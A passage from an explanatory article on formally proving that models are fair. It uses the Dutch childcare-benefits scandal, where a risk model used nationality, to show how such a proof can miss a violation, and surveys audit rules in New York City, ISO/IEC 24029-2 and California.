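| The decision stays the same if some past labels were wrong | reviews that depended on doubtful past findings | errors shared by most of the past findings |

The first check would have been the most useful, although anyone could have seen from the list of inputs, without a solver, that the model used nationality. The check would have worked only if someone had included nationality among the protected attributes. The EU's Race Equality Directive excludes differences of treatment based on nationality, and the Dutch authority relied on data protection law instead. An analyst who verified the model only for race and sex could have obtained a correct proof and missed the violation.

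The group comparison would have been unusually easy because the tax authority held records of everyone who applied, so it could have counted the reviews directly, without a population model. Foreign parents had to be living in the country lawfully to qualify. The authority could have cited this rule to justify an extra check of their residence status, but not to justify treating foreign nationality as a sign of risk.

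Most of the damage came after the model scored an application. Officials reviewed high-scoring applications without being told why the scores were high. Parents could lose their payments during an investigation, and many had to repay a full year's benefits over a small error, such as a missing signature. The scandal harmed tens of thousands of families, and the Dutch government resigned over it in January 2021. Removing nationality from the model would have changed which parents came under review, but a Dutch parent with a missing signature could still have been told to repay the full year.

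### Has anyone accepted a proof?

As of December 2026, no regulator, court or technical standard is known to have accepted or required a formal proof that a model is fair. The official requirements that come closest rely on statistics or documents. New York City, for example, has required annual independent audits of automated hiring tools since 2023. Auditors calculate selection rates and their ratios by sex and by race or ethnicity, usually from past decisions, and employers publish the results. The city doesn't set a minimum ratio, so an employer can report a ratio of 0.5 and still comply with the audit law.

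The international standard ISO/IEC 24029-2, published in 2023, describes how to use formal methods to assess how robust neural networks are to changes in their input. It doesn't define fairness or set a fairness requirement.

California's employment regulations leave more room for formal proofs. Since October 2025, they have treated bias testing as relevant evidence when a worker brings a discrimination claim over an automated system. The quality, scope and date of the tests matter, and so does the employer's response to the results. An employer could submit a formal proof under these rules, and the worker's lawyers could then ask which inputs the proof held fixed and whether the employer had changed the model since.
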